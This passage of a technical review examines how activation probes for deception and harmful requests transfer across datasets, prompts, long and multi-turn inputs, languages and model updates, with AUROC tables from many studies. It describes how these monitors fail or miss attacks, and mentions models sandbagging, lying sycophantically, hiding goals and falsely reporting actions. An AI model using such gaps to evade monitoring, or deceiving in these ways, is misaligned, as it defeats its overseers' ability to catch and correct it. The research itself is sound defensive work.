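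Instructed pairs don't guarantee good transfer either. A probe that Natarajan and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-9B using Apollo's default instructions had an AUROC of 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a part of the MASK benchmark in which the model lies under pressure about facts it knows. Gemma wrote its own replies for these tests, so either the smaller model or its different way of lying could explain the low scores.

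Probes can transfer easily between topics when the format stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography in the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct perfectly separated lies about science and history from honest answers. However, all three topics used the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested the effect of narrow training data more directly, on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but it fell sharply when the style of the text changed. Adding several styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on unseen styles to about 0.98 for both the 4B and 27B models. Probes had seemed to do worse under these shifts on larger models, but this pattern disappeared when the training data was more varied. A new style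 is a smaller change than a new kind of deception, so this result doesn't show that training on varied styles would fix the transfer from roleplaying to sandbagging.

### Probes that follow the prompt

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) reports a stricter test on Llama-3.3-70B, the model Apollo used. The model answered the same factual questions as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 characters who reject the facts, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a party member from Orwell's *1984*. The researchers then rebuilt eight earlier probes and checked whether these ranked the true answers above the false ones.

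In the first version of the test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can identify the false answers from the prompt alone. In the second version, both answers follow the character's prompt, so the probe has to tell them apart by the answers themselves.

Three further tests separate truth from something that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood.** Earlier examples in the prompt reward false answers, so the model expects another false one.
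- **Persona belief.** The model plays someone who privately holds a false belief, such as that 7 × 6 is 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

The table gives the AUROC for five of the probes.

| Training data | Own prompt | Shared prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
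|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, instructed pairs | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, roleplay | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat, paired replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The score of Apollo's instructed-pair probe falls from 0.862 to below chance once both answers share a prompt. This makes sense because only the instruction differed between the two classes in its training data, so most of that signal is gone when the instruction stays the same. The DolusChat probe was trained on nearly 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies, paired so that both follow the same prompt, and its score hardly changed. But on the compliance test, it ranked almost every false answer above the true one.

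The new probe was trained on plain and negated facts, and on questions in which the prompt demands the wrong answer. The true answer to those questions breaks the instruction and is less likely than the wrong one, so the probe could not learn to use compliance or likelihood as a proxy for truth. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are therefore unsurprising. The 0.976 with a shared prompt is better evidence, because the training data contained no characters of this kind. Other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe that relies on the question "Did you lie?" scored almost perfectly on the three extra tests but only 0.171 with a shared prompt.

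These tests count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as a helpful assistant. One could reasonably reject that label on the grounds that an actor playing a flat-earther deceives nobody. In that case, the low scores with a shared prompt would not count against Apollo's probe as a detector of deceptive intent. The compliance test is harder to dismiss, because a monitor that flags rule-breaking as dishonesty would flag an agent for refusing an instruction to lie.

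### Some kinds of lying transfer badly

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well probes transfer between many kinds of truth and lying on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four, and on some of the insider trading, sandbagging and roleplaying data. They barely beat chance on sycophantic lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. To collect these lies, Ying and colleagues asked the model science and maths questions, then asked them again with a note that the user was an expert who preferred a particular answer. They kept the cases in which the model changed its answer to match.

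A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has directions that work for all these kinds of lying, and that training on one kind fails to find them. The joint probe had seen examples of every kind in training, so its results show that one linear probe can cover several known kinds of deception. They don't show whether it would catch a kind missing from the training set.

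Training a model to be a chat assistant may make sycophancy harder to detect. Probes for other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70B base model, but 0.62 in the chat model.

Ying and colleagues could also predict which transfers would fail. They compared the weight vectors of a probe trained on dataset $A$ and a probe trained on dataset $B$, using

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

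where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations in $B$. This measure explained 98% of the variance in the AUROC of transfers, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on dataset $B$. If the probe trained on $B$ ranks its examples almost perfectly, another probe with highly correlated scores has to rank them well too. The measure helps to explain failures, but it can't predict them without labels, because computing it requires a probe trained on $B$. A developer who has those labels can measure the transfer directly.

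### One probe or several

If different kinds of lying need different probes, a developer might train one for each. Natarajan and colleagues tried this on Gemma-2-9B. They varied only the wording of the instruction, because it had by far the largest effect on their probes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote instruction pairs for 16 types of deception, including white lies, bluffing, concealment and forgery, and 34 more pairs that framed honesty in other ways. They tested the probes on ten datasets.

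| Choice of probe | Mean AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's default instructions | 0.689 | |
| Best single probe, chosen on a validation set | 0.721 | +0.032 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | +0.108 |

A better universal instruction helped only a little. Matching the probe to the dataset helped more, especially on the MASK data with known facts, where the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697. The default probe already scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, so there was little room for improvement.

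The 0.797 overstates how well the probes would do on new data, because Natarajan and colleagues chose each probe by its score on the test data. With 16 candidates, one will often score well by luck. To check this, they split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance, so luck doesn't explain all of the differences between probes.

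They also tested whether a developer could pick the right probe from the type of deception alone. For each of the 16 types, they generated dialogues in which a model did or did not deceive in that way. The matching probe beat the default one for 12 types but was among the best three for only 8. Because these dialogues came from instructions to deceive in a named way, they resemble the training data more than real incidents would.

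One example shows why the default probe did so badly on MASK. The prompt makes the model a spokesperson for Boeing and tells it to protect the company's reputation. When a customer asks whether Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes, the model answers truthfully, but the default probe flags the answer as deceptive. The probe for outright lies correctly classifies it as honest. The default probe made the same mistake in the compliance test, where telling the truth also means ignoring an instruction.

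Even the best matched probes scored well below probes trained on the test datasets themselves, which had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations clearly separate the two classes in each dataset, at least partly through features specific to that dataset, but training on an instruction pair seldom finds a direction that separates them.

### Finding the part of a probe that transfers

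Yoo and Skapars asked whether a probe trained on one dataset could find a better direction if it had fewer features to choose from. They trained on roleplaying and tested on the two versions of insider trading and on sandbagging, all with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The method has five steps:

1. Average the activations over each reply and standardise them with the mean and variance of the roleplaying data.
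2. Find the 100 principal components of the roleplaying data, the directions along which its activations vary most.
3. Train an ordinary probe on all the activation values, as a baseline. It had an AUROC of 0.706 when the model reports to its manager about the trade, 0.874 when it confirms an earlier lie, and 0.606 on sandbagging.
4. Start with no components and add them one at a time. Each time, retrain the probe on the roleplaying labels and keep the component that most improves the AUROC on labelled target examples. Stop when no component adds more than 0.001.
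5. Score the finished probe on target examples that the search did not use.

The search stopped after 8 to 15 components on average. The resulting probes reached 0.929 on the insider trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging, close to probes trained on the targets themselves, although their weights came only from the roleplaying labels. So the roleplaying data contained the information needed to detect the other kinds of deception, and the ordinary probe had put weight on features that don't transfer.

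The useful components were hard to find in other ways. Choosing the components with the most variance didn't work on the two difficult targets, and choosing those with the largest weights in the roleplaying probe gave about the same results as the baseline. Even the components that best separated honest from deceptive replies in the sandbagging data scored below chance on that data when the probe's weights came from roleplaying. This can happen when a component separates the classes in both datasets but in opposite directions.

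The search requires labelled target data, and a developer with several hundred labels could train on the target instead. Yoo and Skapars therefore tried to choose components without target labels. For each of the 100 components, they gave GPT-5-mini the eight roleplaying examples with the highest values on that component and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast between the two groups and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. No component scored above 6, and 19 scored 6 in both runs. One of those 19 separated denying or deflecting from giving details. A component that mostly separated talk of medical leave from talk of projects scored 3.

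A probe restricted to these 19 components had an AUROC of 0.881 on the insider trading reports, which closed 78% of the gap between the baseline and the search with target labels. On sandbagging it reached 0.662 and closed 25% of the gap. The second version of insider trading is a weak test because the baseline was already high. A probe restricted to the 19 components with the most variance did much worse on the two difficult targets, so the gain didn't come only from using fewer features.

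This method takes little effort to try when a developer has one labelled dataset and expects to use the monitor on other kinds of data. But the evidence covers only one model and one training set, and includes only one clear success. The language model's judgement is also far from reliable, since the search with target labels had selected the component about medical leave for two of the three targets.

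### Whether the labels can be trusted

All these comparisons assume that the labels are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in someone in order to achieve something. Chughtai also co-wrote the Apollo paper. Smith and colleagues give three reasons.

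Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model trained to misbehave after a hidden trigger may be similar. To tell a reflex from an attempt to mislead, researchers have to change what the other party believes and see whether the behaviour changes too.

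Second, the model may be playing a role. In one MASK prompt, the model is a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, but it seldom did so for prompts from real applications. The insider trading test has the same weakness, because the model plays a bot with an elaborate backstory.

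Third, a prompt can change what the model believes. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different model, it was very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. But after a MASK prompt, telling Gemini to stop roleplaying almost always worked. If Gemini really believes it is Qwen, its claim to be Qwen is an honest mistake, and a dataset that labels it a lie is wrong.

If the deceptive examples come from contrived scenarios and the harmless ones from ordinary chat, a deception probe could score well by detecting the contrivance instead of the deception. This problem is more worrying because models seem to represent whether they are being tested. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues found that linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B can separate test prompts from prompts in real use, and that the probes correctly classify existing safety tests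 as tests.

Smith and colleagues claim that nobody can currently show that deception probes work on strategic deception, though they don't claim that the probes will fail on it. A company would need good evidence that a probe works before it paused a deployment over the probe's alarm.

People who build these probes can aim to detect statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its intention. Cooney and colleagues keep only questions that the model answers correctly under a harmless prompt, which gives at least some evidence that it knows the truth. Smith and colleagues think this target is easier but object that the model's belief may change with the prompt.

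Probes can also be tested on falsehoods that nobody set up for an experiment. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests lie detectors, including probes, on Chinese models that give false answers on censored topics. The models give these answers without an assigned character or invented scenario, which removes much of the doubt about whether they are role-playing. The false answers could still be a trained reflex.

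Some examples can be clearly labelled as deceptive because the model writes a plan to deceive in its reasoning. But a test built only from these examples can't show whether a probe detects deception that the model doesn't write down, which is where a probe would be most useful.

The best option for a developer today is to use labels that don't depend on intention, like those in AgentDecept, which come from checking agents' reports against the record. Whether an agent claimed to have sent an email that it never sent is a question of fact, and a company has good reason to catch such false reports even if they are only a bad habit. Smith and colleagues also see agents as a promising direction, because an agent's actions can contradict its words. If a probe does well on this test, a developer can trust it to detect false reports, but its score is weak evidence that it would catch a model that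 hides its goals. A developer could get closer to testing for that by varying what the recipient of the report already knows. If an agent still claims to have sent the email after the user has said that it never arrived, the claim is more likely to be a habit than an attempt to deceive.

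## How probes for harmful requests transfer

Harmful requests are easier to label than deception because a reader can usually tell from the text that a prompt asks for help with a crime, without knowing what the model believes or intends. Easier labelling does not guarantee that probes for these requests will transfer better, because harmful and harmless prompts also tend to differ in vocabulary, length and phrasing, and a probe can learn any of these differences instead of the harm.

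### Learning the wording instead of the harm

Wang, Wei and colleagues make the strongest published case against these probes in *False Sense of Security* (2026). They trained each probe on one of seven public sets of malicious prompts and one of four sets of harmless prompts, using at most 500 prompts from each. The probes were support vector machines, another way to fit a boundary between two classes, and they read the last token's activation at the last layer.

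Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two sets. The table shows the results on other datasets when the harmless training prompts came from Alpaca. Dolly contains only harmless prompts, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain only malicious ones.

| Model and malicious training set | Dolly, wrongly flagged | HarmBench, caught | AdvBench, caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, BeaverTailsEval | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
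| Gemma-3-27B, ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BeaverTailsEval | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, BeaverTailsEval | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ForbiddenQuestions | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

These figures depend on a fixed threshold, so some of the drop could come from a shift in all the scores. A shift can't explain all of it, because in five of the six rows the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the malicious HarmBench prompts. One likely cause is that the probe learned to separate questions from instructions, since ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, whereas Alpaca, HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions.

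Wang and colleagues looked for such shortcuts in four ways:

- **Word counts.** A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on held-out prompts from the training sets, and usually above 95%.
- **Cleaned prompts.** GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each malicious prompt but kept its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the cleaned prompts. Accuracy fell by 63 to 91 percentage points compared with the original test prompts.
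- **Paraphrases.** GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts. The probes now correctly passed 83% to 100% of them.
- **Alarming words.** XSTest is a set of 250 safe prompts, such as one about killing a Python process, and 200 unsafe counterparts with similar words. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe ones.

The cleaned prompts are the best evidence that the probes relied on phrasing. The paraphrases are weaker evidence, because a probe that classifies every unfamiliar prompt as harmless would also label nearly all of them harmless. The low detection rates on HarmBench and AdvBench suggest that some of the probes came close to doing this.

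*The Illusion of Intent* also found that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of similar probes from 1.0 to below 0.10, meaning the probes then ranked the two classes almost backwards. A 2026 test by Schwarz, summarised in Balani and Panda's *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), used harmless prompts that matched the harmful ones in topic and form. A difference-of-means probe that had scored at least 0.996 on unrelated sources scored between 0.59 and 0.69 on the matched prompts.

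### What more varied training data changes

Wang and colleagues' experiments don't establish their conclusion that superficial pattern-learning is inherent to probing. When all the malicious prompts come from one source and all the harmless ones from another, a probe that detects the source does as well in training as one that detects harm. Trying other layers, a small neural network and base models made little difference, but none of those changes removes the problem in the data.

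*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tests a more varied training set, using nine datasets of malicious inputs and leaving out each in turn. On a Llama model, the probes' AUROC on the dataset left out ranged from 0.80 to 0.98 and averaged 0.90, with 0.81 on HarmBench and 0.98 on AdvBench. These results are only loosely comparable with those of Wang and colleagues, because AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and all nine tests share one pool of harmless prompts, so perhaps only the malicious inputs are new to the probe. Still, a probe that ranks unseen malicious inputs this well has learned something that its training datasets have in common.

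Training on harmless prompts that look harmful also helps, but the probes still transfer less well to another dataset. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, in which both safe and unsafe prompts contain alarming words. On types of prompt left out of training, the probes had an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text. On OR-Bench, built differently by other people, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts.

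Probes for harmful requests do not clearly transfer better than probes for deception. But developers have a better chance of fixing poor transfer, because harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them are much easier to collect and label than lies.

### Why short training texts fail on long inputs

Kramár and colleagues trained their probes for cyberattack requests on the more realistic mix of data described earlier, and tested them on inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The training data included no long inputs, but Gemini can process about a million tokens. To build long test inputs, the team added code from public repositories to requests. The harmless inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The attack request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

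On these inputs, a linear probe with mean pooling missed 99.1% of the attacks. A small example shows why. Suppose each token in a harmful passage of 50 tokens scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm above zero. For an input of $n$ tokens, the average score is

$$\frac{50 \times 4 - (n - 50)}{n} = \frac{250}{n} - 1.$$

| Input length | Average with the passage | Average without it |
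|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 1.50 | −1 |
| 250 tokens | 0.00 | −1 |
| 5,000 tokens | −0.95 | −1 |
| 900,000 tokens | −0.9997 | −1 |

Once the input exceeds 250 tokens, the probe no longer flags the passage, even though it is just as harmful. A lower threshold wouldn't help much, because at 5,000 tokens the passage changes the average by only 0.05, and ordinary differences in topic between harmless inputs could easily change it by more.

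Attention pooling delays this dilution but doesn't prevent it, because the weights of all tokens have to add up to 1. If each token in the 50-token passage gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary token, the passage counts as much as 7,500 ordinary tokens. That is most of the weight in a short prompt, but less than 1% in an input of 900,000 tokens.

### Pooling designs for long inputs

Kramár and colleagues compared several designs that look for a strong local signal:

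- **Exponential moving average.** The probe keeps a running average in which the newest token counts for half, and reports the highest value it reaches. This method comes from earlier work at Anthropic.
- **MultiMax.** A small neural network first transforms each activation, and the probe then computes several scores per token. It takes the highest value of each score across the whole input and adds them up.
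- **Maximum of rolling means.** The probe computes an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and reports the highest one.

In the example above, a window inside the harmful passage averages 4, however long the input is. If one stray token scores 4 among nine ordinary ones, the window averages only −0.5 when all ten have equal weight. Using the maximum token score instead would raise an alarm in both cases.

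The team also used AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. After about 2,500 attempts, it found a more complicated method similar to MultiMax. The table shows the errors on long and multi-turn inputs. The last column covers harmless conversations about security that resemble the attacks.

| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn lookalikes flagged |
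|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% |
| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 3.3% |
| Maximum of rolling means | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 4.8% | 1.7% | 32.1% | 6.6% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% |

Two changes each fixed the problem with long inputs. Changing the pooling while keeping the short training data cut the share of missed attacks from 87.9% to 3.0%. Keeping attention pooling and adding long training data cut it to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for long inputs don't fit in the accelerators' memory.

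Multi-turn attacks remained difficult to detect, even though the training data included such conversations. The probes in the table with tolerable false alarm rates missed at least a quarter of the attacks. A variant of the rolling-means probe that used MultiMax's pooling at test time missed 22%. The moving-average probe missed only 5.4%, but it flagged three quarters of the harmless lookalikes. The false alarm rates in the last column are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the test had only 61 harmless lookalikes, so these rates are rough.

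Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer requires both a suitable design and diverse training data. Their long inputs don't show this by themselves, because either change was enough there. The conclusion rests more on the results as a whole, in which no design was best on every kind of data. How much the multi-turn training data helped is unknown, because the paper has no comparison without them. The size of the errors also depends on how the team set the threshold. They counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and a developer who gave the two equal weight would miss fewer attacks and get more false alarms. (The figures are for probes alone, although Gemini's probes can also pass uncertain cases to a prompted classifier.)

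### Unseen languages

Probes can perform almost as well in a new language. Wiryadi (2026) translated the outside test sets that McKenzie and colleagues used for their high-stakes probes into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data, and scored the translations without retraining the probes. The mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma-3-12B. Moving from synthetic training messages to realistic English text reduced performance much more, by between 6% and 13%.

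Indonesian may be a favourable case, and the result also depends on the choice of harmless examples. Balani and Panda trained probes for harmful requests on English prompts and tested them on machine translations into nine languages. With easy negatives, the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca. With hard negatives, both classes came from XSTest, so the harmless prompts also sounded alarming. The table shows the AUROC for six of the languages.

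| Language | Easy negatives, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard negatives, Qwen2.5-7B | Hard negatives, Aya-Expanse-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Vietnamese | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The probe seems to work in every language when the negatives are easy, but with hard negatives its AUROC in Amharic is 0.56, barely better than chance. Aziz and colleagues had earlier tested 23 languages with clearly harmless negatives. They concluded that models represent harm about equally well in all of them, so a new threshold would fix most of the problem. A new threshold would not improve the Amharic result, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

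Poor translation explains only part of the drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched about equally well, but on Qwen the AUROC fell by 0.208 for Telugu, 0.039 for Arabic and 0.019 for Vietnamese. Another possible cause is that the model splits some languages into many more tokens, with Telugu using more than eight per English word. However, Hindi has about as many tokens per word as Amharic on Qwen, and its AUROC fell far less. Nine languages are too few to separate the causes.

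The high scores in the table are probably higher than the probe would get on new prompts. It was trained on all the English prompts and tested on translations of the same prompts. With more than 3,500 weights and only 450 prompts, it could have partly memorised individual prompts and recognised their translations. Tsatsos kept related XSTest prompts together when splitting the data and got 0.88 to 0.93 in English, although on different models. A better test would use new prompts in each language, preferably written by native speakers, and include harmless ones that sound alarming.

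### When the monitored model changes

Updating the monitored model also changes a probe's input, because the same text then produces different activations. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two 2024 models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and ran them unchanged on updated versions. Some updates quantised the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Others used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its weights, or QLoRA, which does the same on a quantised model.

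| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 | Probes that fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% | 0% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% | 14% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% | 14% |

The loss depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, 57% of probes for personal data lost at least 0.05, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for separating safe from unsafe XSTest prompts. One fine-tuning taught the models to rewrite text without personal data, which may have changed the activations that the personal-data probes used.

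For harmful requests, the median AUROC fell by 0.024, but recall at 1% false positives fell by 0.10. The recall figure is noisy because each test set had only about 150 negatives. The percentages in the table are also less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent results, because the results for fine-tuned models come from only eight fine-tunings, each tested with many layers and training samples.

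The updated models still contained most of the information the probes needed. When Duan retrained 42 probes on the new activations, they recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance. Restoring an old probe does not necessarily take any labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model, and save both sets of activations.
2. Fit a matrix $A$ that maps each new activation $x'$ to the old activation $x$ for the same prompt, so that $Ax' \approx x$.
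3. Keep the old probe and score new texts with $w \cdot (Ax') + b$.

In a separate test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair and this method repaired them all. Duan's standard was lenient, counting a probe as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, but the detailed results exceed it. The probes for personal data returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. Mappings fitted to randomly mismatched pairs of activations made the scores worse. The method requires the old model or activations saved from it, so a developer should save some before replacing a model. Leask and Al Moubayed also found that, in some cases, simple transformations of the activations explain part of the poor transfer from base to fine-tuned models.

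### From a base model to its successors

Tsatsos found much smaller losses after apparently larger changes. He trained probes on four base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families and applied them unchanged to two successors of each, the developer's chat model and a DeepSeek-R1 distillation. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the distillations on 800,000 samples produced with its stronger reasoning model. The AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on XSTest and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on OR-Bench.

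The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had nevertheless rotated by 17° to 35°. A rotation of this size should lower a probe's score only slightly. In the idealised case described earlier, the separation $d'$ shrinks with the cosine of the angle, so a probe at 30° to the best direction keeps 87% of it. If the best probe scores 0.93, the old probe should score 0.90. In the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than expected from the angles, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probes' output.

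Duan's results are consistent with this. Both studies used XSTest, where Duan's probes also lost very little, a median of 0.005. Tsatsos also chose the best layer for each model, while Duan included early and late layers, where probes may be more fragile. A developer with a probe for personal data or harmful requests in general can't assume it will do as well as one for XSTest.

The false positive rate at a fixed threshold was less stable than the ranking. On the base models, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful, and on the distilled models they flagged 38% to 68% at the same threshold. A developer who checked only the AUROC after the update would have missed this increase.

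Moving a probe to an unrelated model is harder, because the new model's activations may have a different number of dimensions, and dimensions with the same index may not mean the same thing. Tsatsos notes that MacDiarmid and colleagues found their directions for detecting sleeper agents transferred well between models with the same base but not across base models. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman (2026) uses unlabelled neutral text to transfer probes to a different model. Simple probes based on mean shifts worked best and matched or beat logistic regression tuned on the original model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) instead describes each activation by its relation to a fixed set of anchor examples, which gives different models a common set of coordinates. These methods are mainly useful when the original labelled data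 is no longer available, because a developer who still has it can run it through the new model and train a new probe in minutes.

### Shifts, losses and remedies

The losses below come from the studies above and are starting points for a developer's own tests.

| Shift | Typical loss | Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| New source of harmful requests | Recall can fall from about 99% to near zero after training on one source; AUROC of 0.80 to 0.98 after training on several | A word-count classifier does as well as the probe | Use several sources for each class |
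| Harmless requests that sound harmful | 29% to 80% flagged | Replacing one alarming word removes the alarm | Add lookalikes to the negatives and reset the threshold |
| Inputs much longer than the training texts | 88% to 99% of attacks missed with attention or mean pooling | Adding harmless text to a harmful request lowers its score | Take the highest window average, or train on long inputs |
| Conversations of several turns | 22% to 33% of attacks missed, even with better pooling | The probe catches single requests but misses the same request built up over several turns | Train on multi-turn attacks and lookalikes, and expect some to get through |
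| Unseen language | 0.01 AUROC for Indonesian; 0.17 to 0.42 for Telugu, Swahili and Amharic when the negatives sound harmful | Results are good only with clearly harmless negatives | Test with lookalikes in each language and add training data where the ranking fails |
| Quantised model | Usually under 0.01 AUROC | Scores change on a fixed set of prompts | Check a sample |
| Fine-tuned model | Median of 0.04 to 0.06 AUROC after LoRA or QLoRA; close to zero for XSTest probes | The alarm rate changes on a fixed set of prompts | Map new activations to old ones, reset the threshold, and retrain if that fails |
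| Different base model | The old weights are usually unusable | The activations differ in size or meaning | Retrain on the original labelled data |

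## Probing compared with prompting a model

A probe learns a behaviour from labelled examples and often fails on data that differ from them. A developer can instead describe the behaviour in a prompt and ask a language model whether a text shows it. This takes no training labels, but a model has to process the text again.

### What each method needs

| Method | Labelled training examples | Extra compute for each text |
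|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | None | One pass of a language model over the text and a question |
| Few-shot prompting | A few, placed in the prompt | The same, plus a pass over the examples |
| Plain probe | Dozens to thousands | Almost none |
| Prompted probing | Fewer than a plain probe | A pass over the question, and sometimes over the text again |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Thousands in the studies below | One pass of the classifier, which can be much smaller than the monitored model |

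Prompted probing combines the two approaches. It adds a question about the behaviour to the text and trains a probe on the activations that follow.

The position of the question affects how much text the model has to process. Suppose a developer monitors a 1,000-token conversation for ten behaviours, with a 40-token question for each. If each question comes before the conversation, the model has to process the conversation ten times, for a total of 10,400 tokens. If the questions come afterwards, it processes the conversation only once, and the total is 1,400 tokens. Often the monitored model has already processed the conversation. *Prompted to Discriminate* therefore adds each question to the model's stored state, reads the activation and then discards the addition, so the model has to process only the 400 question tokens.

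### Prompted probing on GPT-4o

Tillman and Mossing compared these methods, except for fine-tuning, on a ChatGPT version of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They used four tasks:

- **Harassment and violence.** Experts labelled 2,610 passages, which include single messages, conversations and text in several languages.
- **Wrong factual answers.** GPT-4o answered each question in SimpleQA, a set of questions chosen to be hard for it, five times. A language model with access to the answer key then marked the answers.
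- **Film-review sentiment.** About 10,000 reviews from Rotten Tomatoes are either positive or negative.

The comparison uses two prompt templates. One introduces the task before the passage and repeats the question after it. The other puts everything after the passage, ending with a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and an instruction to answer yes or no. Introducing the task first helped only slightly, so the main results use the second template, which takes less compute. Both templates convert conversations into plain text with the speakers' names, so that GPT-4o judges the conversation instead of continuing it. The probe is a logistic regression on the last token before the answer, at 75% of the model's depth.

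The zero-shot score is the difference between the model's scores (logits) for "Yes" and "No" as the next word. For few-shot prompting, Tillman and Mossing put 1 to 32 labelled examples before the passage.

In the learning curves, prompted probing had its largest advantage over a plain last-token probe when labels were scarce, and the gap narrowed as the training set grew. Zero-shot prompting was a strong baseline, but prompted probes, plain probes and probes on sparse autoencoder features could all beat it with enough data. Adding few-shot examples to the prompt did not help, and on harassment and violence more examples tended to make the results worse. The examples are often hundreds of tokens long, so a prompt with 32 of them is very long.

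Probes had their largest advantage over prompting on wrong factual answers, though the dataset may partly explain this. Tillman and Mossing kept only questions that GPT-4o got right all five times or wrong all five times. All five answers to a question therefore have the same label, and a probe can score well by recognising the kind of obscure question that GPT-4o gets wrong. Such a probe would still be useful for warning users about unreliable answers, but the result is weak evidence that probes can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question.

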